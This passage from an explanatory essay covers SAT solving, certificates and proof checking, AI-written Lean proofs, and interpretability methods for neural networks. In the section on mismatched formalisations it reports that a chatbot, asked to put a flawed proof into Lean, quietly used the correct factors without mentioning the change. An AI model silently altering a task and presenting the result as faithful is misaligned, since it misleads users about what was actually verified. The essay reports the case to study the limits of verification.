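They resolve the last two clauses to get not-z, then use not-z twice, once to derive not-x and once to derive (x or not-y). Their refutation has ten lines. A tree-like version would have to derive not-z twice, which takes thirteen lines counting every repetition. These five clauses also have a nine-line tree-like refutation, so reuse gains nothing here. For some families of larger formulas, though, the shortest tree-like proofs are exponentially longer than the shortest general ones.

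### Learning from conflicts

DPLL keeps no record of why a branch failed. *Conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL) works out a reason for the failure and adds it to the formula as a new clause. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes CDCL as the dominant approach in modern high-performance solvers.

Suppose the five clauses belong to a larger formula, and the solver happens to start with an unrelated variable, w. One possible run is:

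1. Choose w = true. None of the five clauses mentions w, so nothing follows for x, y or z.
2. Choose x = true. The clause (not-x or z) forces z to be true, and (not-y or not-z) then forces y to be false.
3. The clause (y or not-z) now has no true literal. This is the *conflict*.
4. Trace the conflict back through the *implication graph*, which has an arrow to each forced value from the values that forced it. Arrows lead from x to z, from z to not-y, and from both z and not-y to the conflict. No arrow leads there from w.
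5. Resolve the failed clause with the clause that forced y. The result is not-z. Add this *learned clause* to the formula.
6. The learned clause holds whatever the values of w and x, so undo both choices and make z false. This is a *backjump*.
7. The clause (not-x or z) forces x to be false, (x or y) forces y to be true, and (x or not-y or z) fails. The solver made no choices after the backjump, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

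DPLL would have switched x to false and failed again, then switched w to false and repeated both failures, reaching four dead ends to CDCL's two. If ten unrelated variables were assigned before x instead of one, DPLL could reach 2,048 dead ends, while CDCL would still reach only two.

In step 5 the solver could have resolved once more, with (not-x or z), and learned not-x. Most solvers stop earlier, as soon as the clause contains only one literal whose value was set at or after the latest choice. This rule is called 1UIP, for "first unique implication point". In the example that point is z, because every path from x to the conflict passes through it. Beame and colleagues cite a comparison in which 1UIP did better than the other learning rules on most benchmarks.

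Beame and colleagues prove that resolution can derive every learned clause from the clauses the solver already had, in a chain that never resolves on the same variable twice. Learning therefore never rules out a solution, and joining the chains of a failed run gives a refutation of the whole formula. For the run above, that refutation is the nine-line proof. It derives not-z as in step 5, then resolves (x or not-y or z) with (x or y) to get (x or z), and that with (not-x or z) to get z, which contradicts not-z. The variable w is in the execution log but not in the proof, just as the attempt with R2 was in Ana's log but not in her derivation.

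### Ideal choices and real ones

If a solver makes the best possible choices, DPLL is as powerful as tree-like resolution and CDCL is as powerful as general resolution, up to a polynomial factor. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche (2009) proved the CDCL result in *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts*. Earlier versions of this result required a preprocessing step or freedoms that no leading solver used.

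The polynomial factor can be large. According to *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023), if a formula with n variables has a refutation with L lines, some CDCL run refutes it in O(n⁴L) steps. For 100 variables and a refutation of 1,000 lines, that allows 100 billion steps, ignoring the constant factor. The theorem also relies on restarts, in which a solver drops all its choices but keeps its learned clauses. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) discusses the open question of whether CDCL could match general resolution without restarts.

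The correspondence is most useful for proving that a search must be slow. Every CDCL run that finds a formula unsatisfiable contains a resolution proof, so if all such proofs for a formula are exponentially long, the solver will take exponential time however it chooses variables. A well-known example is the pigeonhole formulas, which encode the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have one of n holes to themselves.

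The converse is much weaker, because a short proof may still be hard to find. Atserias and Müller (2019) prove in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution refutation in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest refutation. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most theorists doubt.

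The proof turns any formula F with three literals per clause into a second formula G. Roughly, G encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If F is satisfiable, this claim is false and has a short disproof. The disproof takes a satisfying assignment of F and finds a true literal in each line of the supposed refutation until it reaches the last line, which has none. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no refutation shorter than exponential length. Anyone with an efficient algorithm for finding short refutations could therefore tell whether F is satisfiable by checking whether the algorithm finishes quickly on G.

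Tree-like proofs are easier to find. Atserias and Müller cite an algorithm that finds them in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Solver designers therefore face a trade-off, because general resolution has shorter proofs but they are harder to find.

Random choices can replace ideal ones in some cases. *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (Atserias, Fichte and Thurley, 2014) analyses a solver that picks both the variable and its value at random. If a formula with n variables has a refutation in which no clause contains more than k literals, the solver refutes it with probability at least 1/2 within O(k² ln(kn) n²ᵏ⁺¹) conflicts. For fixed k this is polynomial in n, though with k = 3 and 100 variables the last factor alone is 10¹⁴. The solver need not learn the clauses of that refutation,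 and the paper proves only that it eventually behaves as if it had. The log of a successful run therefore contains a proof, but its clauses may be much longer, and it may not be the short proof a mathematician would choose.

Real solvers use fixed rules of thumb for their choices. Solvers differ most in this control strategy, since their propagation and learning are largely standard. A common rule, VSIDS, gives higher scores to variables that have appeared in recent conflicts and chooses the variable with the highest score. *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* cites proofs that neither a fixed variable order nor a rule like VSIDS is enough to match general resolution on every formula, although the result for rules like VSIDS does not hold if the solver periodically erases its scores.

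None of this explains why solvers do so well on industrial formulas. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review several proposed explanations and find gaps in each. For example, many industrial formulas divide into loosely connected clusters of variables, and solvers often do better on such formulas, but there are strong counterexamples. Singh and colleagues propose that some formulas are easy because a solver can work through them in chunks and carry only a small summary from one chunk to the next. They prove that such formulas have short resolution proofs, and that these include the formulas for checking whether floating-point addition gives the same result in either order. But their analysis assumes a solver that makes ideal choices.

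### The Ordering Principle without ideal choices

In *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) proved that a CDCL solver with no ideal or random choices refutes one family of formulas in polynomial time, whereas every DPLL solver needs exponential time, even with ideal choices. To their knowledge, this is the first polynomial bound for a completely deterministic CDCL solver.

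The formulas negate the Ordering Principle, which states that every finite ordered set has a smallest element. Each variable represents the statement "i is smaller than j" for two different elements i and j. The clauses require that the order is transitive, that no two elements are each smaller than the other, and that every element has some smaller element. Six elements give 30 variables and 141 clauses. The clauses contradict each other because repeatedly moving to a smaller element eventually leads back to one already visited.

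Samar and colleagues rely on earlier proofs that these formulas have short general refutations but only exponentially long tree-like ones. The lower bound for DPLL follows immediately. For CDCL, they work out every clause that the solver learns. Their result holds under these conditions:

- The solver chooses variables by VSIDS with a decay factor of at most 1/2.
- It restarts after every conflict.
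- It never deletes a learned clause.
- It learns clauses by 1UIP, and whenever it chooses a variable it makes it false.
- A preprocessor puts the variables in a particular order, which the solver uses to break ties.

After each conflict, this version of VSIDS multiplies every variable's score by the decay factor, then adds 1 to the score of each variable in the new clause. The solver chooses the unassigned variable with the highest score. With a factor of 1/2, a variable that is missing from the newest clause scores less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to 1. Variables in the newest clause score at least 1, so the solver always chooses among them first. With a factor of 0.95, a variable that appears only in the two preceding clauses scores 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85, so the solver could choose it before one that appears only in the newest clause, which scores 1.

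The learned clauses follow a recognisable mathematical argument. With six elements, the solver first assumes that none of 2 to 5 is smaller than 1, which forces 6 to be smaller than 1. None of 2 to 5 can be smaller than 6, because it would then also be smaller than 1, and 1 cannot be smaller than 6 because 6 is smaller than 1. So 6 has no smaller element, which is a conflict. The solver learns that at least one of 2 to 5 is smaller than 1, and next that at least one of 2 to 4 is.

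The solver then shortens the lists for other elements in the same way, until it learns that 1 is smaller than 2. Its last learned clause is that 2 or 3 is smaller than 1. It can't be 2, because 1 is smaller than 2, so 3 must be smaller than 1. Then 1 cannot be smaller than 3, and neither can 2, because 2 would then be smaller than 1. But the solver learned earlier that 1 or 2 is smaller than 3. This contradiction does not depend on any choices, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

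For n ≥ 6 elements, the solver reaches exactly n(n − 1)/2 − 3 conflicts, which is 12 for six elements and 432 for thirty. Samar and colleagues also ran a solver with the same settings on instances of up to thirty elements, and it learned the clauses they had predicted.

The preprocessor limits the result most, because it was made for this family of formulas and returns an arbitrary order for others. It sorts the clauses by length and uses the longest and shortest to work out which elements each variable compares. Samar and colleagues say that tie-breaking is also important in their proof. Practical solvers also delete learned clauses to save memory. However, Samar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a practical solver, Glucose, refuted these formulas in polynomial time with a decay factor of 0.6 but not with 0.95. Fast decay therefore seems to help outside the exact conditions of the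 theorem.

Samar and colleagues point out that DPLL with ideal choices is fast on some other formulas where CDCL with a rule like VSIDS is not, so the theorem doesn't show that CDCL is better than DPLL on every formula.

### A search recorded as a circuit

The theory of proof length is of little use for satisfiable formulas, because a lucky solver might guess a solution at once. But Huang and Darwiche (2011) show in *The Language of Search* that if a DPLL solver keeps searching until it has found every solution, the trace of its search is a logical circuit equivalent to the original formula.

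Their example has three clauses, (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not-x₂ or not-x₃) and (not-x₁ or x₂ or not-x₃). A search that takes the variables in order finds the following:

- If x₁ and x₂ are both false, there is no solution.
- If x₁ is false and x₂ is true, x₃ must be false.
- If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, x₃ must be false.
- If x₁ and x₂ are both true, x₃ can have either value.

This makes four satisfying assignments out of eight. To turn the search into a circuit, replace each choice of a variable x by "(not-x and the false branch) or (x and the true branch)". After removing the dead ends, the circuit is:

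(not-x₁ and x₂ and not-x₃) or (x₁ and ((not-x₂ and not-x₃) or x₂))

The part that requires x₃ to be false occurs twice, and a program can store it once and point to it from both places.

The circuit makes it easy to count solutions. When x₁ is false, there is one solution. When x₁ is true, there is one solution with x₂ false and two with x₂ true, because x₃ can then be either true or false. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

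One can compute probabilities the same way. Suppose the variables are independent, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. If x₁ is false, the formula holds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If x₁ is true, it holds with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 = 0.94. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.75. If the probabilities change, one can repeat these calculations without searching again.

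Multiplying the probabilities of the three original clauses would give about 0.768, which is wrong because the clauses share variables. In the circuit, the parts joined by "and" share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The alternatives joined by "or" exclude each other, so their probabilities can be added. But in the provenance expression for the five-road map, several routes can be open at once, so adding their probabilities would count some cases twice.

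Huang and Darwiche also prove that the way a search proceeds determines which class of circuits, or language, it can produce. They describe three languages. A *free binary decision diagram* (FBDD) tests each variable at most once on any path, and an *ordered* one (OBDD) also tests the variables in the same order on every path. A search produces the third language, a subset of *deterministic decomposable negation normal form* (d-DNNF), when it splits a formula into parts that share no variables and solves each part separately.

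| How the search proceeds | Language of its traces | Questions with fast answers |
|---|---|---|
| Any variable next | FBDD | How many solutions? What are they? |
| Same variable order on every branch | OBDD | The same, and whether two formulas are equivalent |
| Any variable next, separate parts solved separately | A subset of d-DNNF | How many solutions? What are they? |

"Fast" here means polynomial in the size of the circuit, which can be enormous. If a formula has no small circuit in a language, no search that produces circuits in that language can finish quickly, whatever variables it chooses. The more permissive searches can produce smaller circuits. Huang and Darwiche ran all three searches on 27 formulas, with a limit of 900 seconds each. The search that splits formulas completed all 27, free ordering completed 24, and fixed ordering completed 21. The three programs also used different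 rules for choosing variables, so they differed in more than the language. The largest circuit from the splitting search had 738,691 connections and represented about 2.5 × 10²⁷ solutions.

Programs that count solutions already search in this way. Oztok and Darwiche report in *An Exhaustive DPLL Algorithm for Model Counting* that the traces of leading counters belong to the same subset of d-DNNF. The traces of their own algorithm belong to a narrower subset, and it performs comparably to those counters.

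This kind of trace differs from a resolution proof. On the four-clause formula with p and q, all four assignments fail. Huang and Darwiche's method merges identical branches, so the whole circuit shrinks to the constant "false". This correctly describes the formula's solutions, but unlike the seven-line refutation from the same search, it gives no reasons that anyone could check.

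## Certificates that let others check an answer

Anyone can confirm the seven-line refutation of the formula with p and q without knowing which program found it. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue that all software for complex tasks should supply such evidence. They define a *certifying algorithm* as one that returns a certificate with each answer. A separate checker reads the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves the answer correct for that input. They want the checker to be simple and users to see easily why the certificate proves the answer.

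### Two rooms for four clerks

Four clerks, A, B, C and D, have to share two rooms. A and B have quarrelled and need separate rooms, and so do B and C, C and D, and D and A. The clerks can be assigned rooms exactly when the graph of quarrels is *bipartite*, meaning that its points can be coloured with two colours so that every connected pair has different colours.

Where an ordinary program would answer only yes, a certifying program also supplies an allocation, with A and C in room 1 and B and D in room 2. The checker then confirms that each of the four quarrels is between people in different rooms.

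If A and C fall out too, the answer changes to no. The certificate is then a cycle with an odd number of quarrels, such as A–B–C–A. If A is in room 1, B must be in room 2 and C in room 1, which forces A into room 2. The program can find this cycle in three steps:

1. Put A in room 1 and everyone who has quarrelled with A in room 2. Note that B, C and D got their room because of A.
2. Look for a quarrel within a room. B and C are both in room 2.
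3. Follow the notes from B and from C back to A. These two paths and the quarrel between B and C form the cycle.

In a larger graph, the program continues assigning rooms until everyone has one. Two people in the same room are either both an even number of steps from the start or both an odd number, so the total length of their two paths is even. If the two have quarreled, the edge between them adds one step and makes the total odd.

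The user only has to understand that an odd cycle rules out an allocation. Only the programmer needs to know that every graph that isn't bipartite contains an odd cycle.

The distances on the five-road map, 0 for s, 2 for a, 3 for b and 6 for t, can also serve as a certificate. The checker confirms that no road raises the distance by more than the road's length. For example, the road from a to t has length 7 and raises the distance by 4. Every route from s to t raises the distance from 0 to 6, so its length must be at least 6, and the route through a and b has length exactly 6. Dijkstra's algorithm and dynamic programming both produce these distances, but the check doesn't depend on how they were found, so a lucky guess would also pass.

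McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They prove that any deterministic program can be made to produce a certificate with at most a constant-factor slowdown. But their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct, so finding a natural certificate still takes ingenuity.

### What the user still has to trust

*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) separates two conditions. The checker must test the certificate correctly, and a certificate that passes the test must prove the answer. The second condition is obvious for the clerks. It is less obvious when the task is to arrange as many simultaneous matches as possible between players who are willing to play each other. If five players sit in a ring and each will play only a neighbour, they can arrange at most two matches. The certificate is the group of all five, since every possible match is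 within the group and five people can form at most two separate pairs. In general, a certificate may need several such groups and some single players, and a short counting argument shows why it works.

Checkers are often small enough to be formally proved correct. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes such proofs for checkers in LEDA, a library of algorithms. Formally verifying the algorithms themselves was not feasible, but the checker for one of the more complex ones fits on one page.

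Even a verified checker cannot detect a wrong input, such as a mistyped income in Ana's file. *RPX* (2026), a system that certifies AI agents' reformulations of optimisation models, has this limitation because its guarantee covers the relation between the numerical models it receives, but not whether they faithfully express a description in ordinary language. Its developers have tested their checker but not formally verified it.

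A failed check shows that the answer or the certificate is wrong, but not which. The essay *Designing Decision-Making Systems to Help Trust Their Answers* points out that the user then has no answer, much as if the program had crashed. A benefits office could pass the claim to a staff member, but an aircraft in bad weather may have no safe default. A system can keep trying until a certificate passes, but on a hard enough problem it may never stop.

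### Proof logs from SAT solvers

If a formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment is the certificate. If it is unsatisfiable, the solver can write each clause it learns to a file called a proof log, ending with the empty clause.

The checker tests each line by *reverse unit propagation*. It sets every literal in the new clause to false and applies unit propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the new clause follows from the earlier ones.

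Suppose the log for the formula with p and q has two lines, the clause p and the empty clause. To check the first line, the checker assumes not-p. Then (p or q) forces q and (p or not-q) forces not-q, which is a contradiction, so the checker may add p. The empty clause has no literals to assume false, so the checker starts from p. It gets q from (not-p or q) and not-q from (not-p or not-q), which is again a contradiction, and accepts the log. The log has two lines where the resolution proof had seven, because the checker reconstructs the steps in between.

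DRAT, a widely used log format, also records which clauses the solver has deleted, so the checker can delete them too. It permits some clauses that don't follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A solver can use this to define new variables. LRAT also lists the numbers of the clauses needed to check each step. The line for p would give the numbers of (p or q) and (p or not-q), so the checker wouldn't have to search for them.

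VeriPB checks logs written as inequalities between whole numbers. It treats "p or q" as p + q ≥ 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a two-stage check in which VeriPB expands the log into explicit steps and CakePB, a formally verified checker, then confirms them. The formula counts as unsatisfiable only if both programs accept.

### How large a certificate can be

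A certificate's size depends heavily on which steps its format allows. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas must be exponentially long, but a format that allows arithmetic has short ones. In an example with three pigeons, a, b and c, and two holes, the variable a1 is 1 if pigeon a is in hole 1 and 0 otherwise.

- Every pigeon needs a hole, so a1 + a2, b1 + b2 and c1 + c2 are each at least 1. All six variables therefore add up to at least 3.
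- No two pigeons can share hole 1, so a1 + b1, a1 + c1 and b1 + c1 are each at most 1. Adding these gives 2(a1 + b1 + c1) ≤ 3. The variables are whole numbers, so a1 + b1 + c1 ≤ 1.
- The same holds for hole 2, so all six variables add up to at most 2, which is a contradiction.

Stephen Cook had already found another short method in 1976, which adds new variables to resolution. Suppose n + 1 pigeons each had one of n holes to themselves. The method removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, that pigeon moves to the hole the removed pigeon left. Now n pigeons each have one of n − 1 holes to themselves, and the new variables describe where they are. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in one hole.

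Some certificates are enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to study the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the positive whole numbers can be given two colours so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. The numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, and the colouring fits in less than a kilobyte. The proof that no colouring works up to 7,825 took about 200 terabytes. A computer can check every line of the proof, but nobody could read it all or learn from it why colouring first fails at 7,825.

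Checking such logs usually takes much longer than producing them. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that logging lengthened the median run of an optimisation solver by 10.7 per cent, though it doubled the running time at the 90th percentile. The solver completed 746 problems without logging and 741 with it. The median check with VeriPB took 5.88 times as long as solving, so a ten-minute run would take about an hour to check. VeriPB could check 712 of the proofs within a ten-hour limit.

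The logs also revealed errors in established software. On four of the problems, Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, wrongly reported a total of nine times that it had found the best possible solution. Exact SCIP, which is designed to avoid rounding errors, gave four wrong results.

The choice of verified checker also affects how long checking takes. *PBLean* (2026) compares CakePB with a checker that works inside Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write formal proofs. On a problem about a graph with 101 points, CakePB took less than a second and the Lean checker took about 200 seconds. The slower checker produces a theorem in Lean rather than a verdict from a separate program.

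A checked log proves only that a formula is unsatisfiable, so a theorem connecting the formula to the original question can be useful. *PBLean* cites work by Heule and Scheucher, who used a SAT solver and a verified checker to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include the corners of an empty convex hexagon. Other researchers then proved in Lean that the geometric question reduces to the SAT formula.

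### Neural networks that write proofs

Checking a certificate doesn't depend on how it was found, so a neural network can write one. A proof that the checker accepts is as reliable as the checker, even if the network often makes mistakes.

Lean checks proofs by treating each statement as a type (in programming, a category of data) and each proof as a program that produces something of that type. For example, a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a program that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in the opposite order. A small part of Lean, the kernel, confirms that each program has the stated type. Authors can add axioms or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a careful check also lists every assumption that a theorem depends on.

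Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a neural network with Lean in 2024 to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, an OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems with proofs in ordinary language, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Three former medallists graded these proofs, so trusting them meant trusting the graders rather than a proof-checking kernel.

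Grading by hand became impractical in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

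They also report that 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave about the same share at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He worries about the majority without a Lean proof and thinks some of them will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

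A result can have a Lean proof without anyone understanding it. One of the manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate, but that apparently almost none of the 372 results had yet been understood by any human.

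### Checking 17 million lines

The most thorough public check of a machine-written proof came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's Claude model. It ran to about 17 million lines. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it on four grounds:

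- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

Using several checkers reduces the risk from a bug in any one of them. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean has had bugs, but the same bug is unlikely to occur in separately written kernels. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers also have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities ran the checks on an inert export of the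 proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes how he checked the proof at the University of Waterloo. He compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran every file through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped find the proof. But the results came from the kernels, and he published his scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

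Explaining the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not fully prove any of them. Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around his proof.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so the kernel accepts a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. A mathematician who forgot this convention could prove a theorem about something other than ordinary subtraction. This risk was lower for the Riemann proof than for most because its statement was in Mathlib before Alpöge began. Four days after OpenAI released its 372 results, Leech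 and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

People can also disagree about what the original problem requires. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical theory. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists convened by OpenAI compared the Lean statement with the official problem and judged that it met the first of the problem's two parts. They did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page written proof.

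The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", and that the official description excludes this unless further properties of the theory are also proved. If that reading is right, the Lean proof, though correct, does not solve that part of the official problem. No kernel can settle this, because the dispute is about what the problem means.

A Lean proof can also match the intended theorem without matching the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The factoring is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x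 + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One lemma in the written paper controls a function's derivatives with four additional derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker claim by a somewhat different route. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code does not verify the written proof, but they do not say the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

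### Proofs that a network ran

Cryptographers have developed ways to prove that a network produced a given output from a given input. The network's owner first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each output, the owner supplies a proof that the committed weights produce it. A customer can then confirm that a company did not secretly substitute a cheaper model, and a claimant can confirm that an office used the same weights for everyone.

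The customer can use random tests to catch errors without repeating the whole calculation. Much of a network's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To test whether A times B equals C, a checker can pick a random column r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r and then A by the result, and compare this with C times r. For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, each test has at most a 1/2 chance of missing the error, so the chance that twenty independent tests all miss it is less than one in a million. Cryptographic systems use more elaborate tests that also work when the weights are hidden.

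Such a proof certifies that the computation was carried out correctly, but the resulting decision can still be wrong. The two-unit network refuses the claimant with exactly 12 months of registration, who is eligible under the rules, and Ana's office could attach a valid proof to that refusal.

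## When a neural network can be said to run an algorithm

A cryptographic proof that a network ran confirms its arithmetic, but neither the proof nor correct outputs show which algorithm, if any, that arithmetic carries out. Griffiths and colleagues want researchers to look inside networks for symbolic processes, which they say requires a better understanding of when one kind of system implements another.

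### Three ways to add two numbers

A pupil adding 47 and 38 adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 4 and 3. A program could instead run two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is between 81 and 90, and the other finds that it ends in 5, so the sum must be 85.

A program could also use angles. On a dial with 100 positions, neighbouring positions are 3.6 degrees apart, so 47 is at 169.2 degrees and 38 is at 136.8. Turning the dial through both angles brings it to 306 degrees, which is position 85. If the program stores the sine and cosine of each angle, it can do this with ordinary multiplication, addition and subtraction:

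- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites *Language models use trigonometry to do addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) as part of the evidence that networks hold some information in forms that a weighted sum cannot recover.

Carrying, estimating and turning the dial give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers whose sum is below 100, but they go wrong in different ways. If the correct sum is 85, a forgotten carry gives 75, while a small error in the angle gives 84 or 86. We therefore need to know which method a network uses to know which mistakes to expect. Asking a language model how it added the numbers only produces another output, and the model could describe carrying even if its network did something else.

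### Building an algorithm into a network

Engineers can choose a network's weights so that it runs a known algorithm. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can compute "x and y" as ReLU(x + y − 1). Applied to R1, this unit outputs 1 if a claimant is both resident and on low income, and 0 otherwise. Unlike in the two-unit network, a long registration can't make up for excess income.

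Finding shortest paths requires taking the smaller of two numbers x and y, which equals x − ReLU(x − y). On the five-road map, the distance to b is the smaller of 5 and 2 + 1, and 5 − ReLU(5 − 3) = 3. The distance to t is the smaller of 9 and 6, and 9 − ReLU(9 − 6) = 6. A network with these two steps carries out the dynamic programming from the earlier example, and its intermediate values are the distances a person would write down.

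Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, give a general procedure for turning an algorithm into a neural network. They describe the algorithm as a circuit of elementary steps, then replace each step with a small ReLU network that computes the same function. The resulting network has roughly as many units as the circuit has steps, and its connections mirror the circuit's. On a digital computer it reproduces the circuit exactly, including what happens when a number grows too large for the machine. They apply the procedure to shortest-path algorithms and to Turing machines (a standard mathematical model of a computer) that stop after a set time.

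Kratsios and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for essentially any circuit, but not that training will find them, since they ask what networks can do with unlimited perfect data and idealised training. A network trained on road maps might compute minimums, or it might have learned some other regularity that works on most maps, and only experiments on that particular network can show which.

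### Reading, removing and transplanting

Suppose a trained network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and returns their sum. A researcher claims that it computes the sum as (a + b) + c and that a group of its units holds a + b.

The researcher could train a second program, called a probe, to predict a + b from the group's activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains enough information to work out the sum, but the network may not use it. The group might hold a and b separately, in which case the probe is doing the addition. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against assuming that a network uses whatever a probe can decode, and give an example from neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise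 it.

The researcher could also switch the group off. If the sums then come out wrong, the group matters, but it could have held a + b, only a, or something that every later unit needs. A system may also compensate for the damage. Hu and colleagues report that silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song immediately, whereas permanent damage disrupts it only temporarily. In language models, later parts of the network can also partly make up for a missing component.

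An *interchange intervention* tests the claim more directly by copying activity from one run into another. The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the group's activity. The researcher then runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but partway through replaces the group's activity with the recording. If the group holds a + b, the network now has 4 + 5 = 9 in place of 1 + 2 = 3, and it should return 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

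This one success would not prove the claim. A group that held b + c would carry over 5 + 6 = 11, and adding 1 also gives 12. A source input with less regular numbers, such as (10, 20, 40), separates the possibilities:

| What the group holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 33 |
| a + c | 12 | 52 |
| b + c | 12 | 61 |
| a only | 9 | 15 |
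| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

*Interchange accuracy* is the share of such predictions that hold. If 930 of 1,000 transplants give the output the algorithm predicts, the accuracy is 93 per cent. That score is more impressive when the output is a sum, which random guesses would almost never get right, than when it is the answer to a yes-or-no question, which they would get right about half the time.

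### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions are a practical test for *causal abstraction*, a relation between a detailed system and a simpler description of it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this relation to define what it means to implement an algorithm. They treat the network and the algorithm as *causal models*, which consist of variables and, for each variable, a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a mechanism, for example by fixing a variable at some value.

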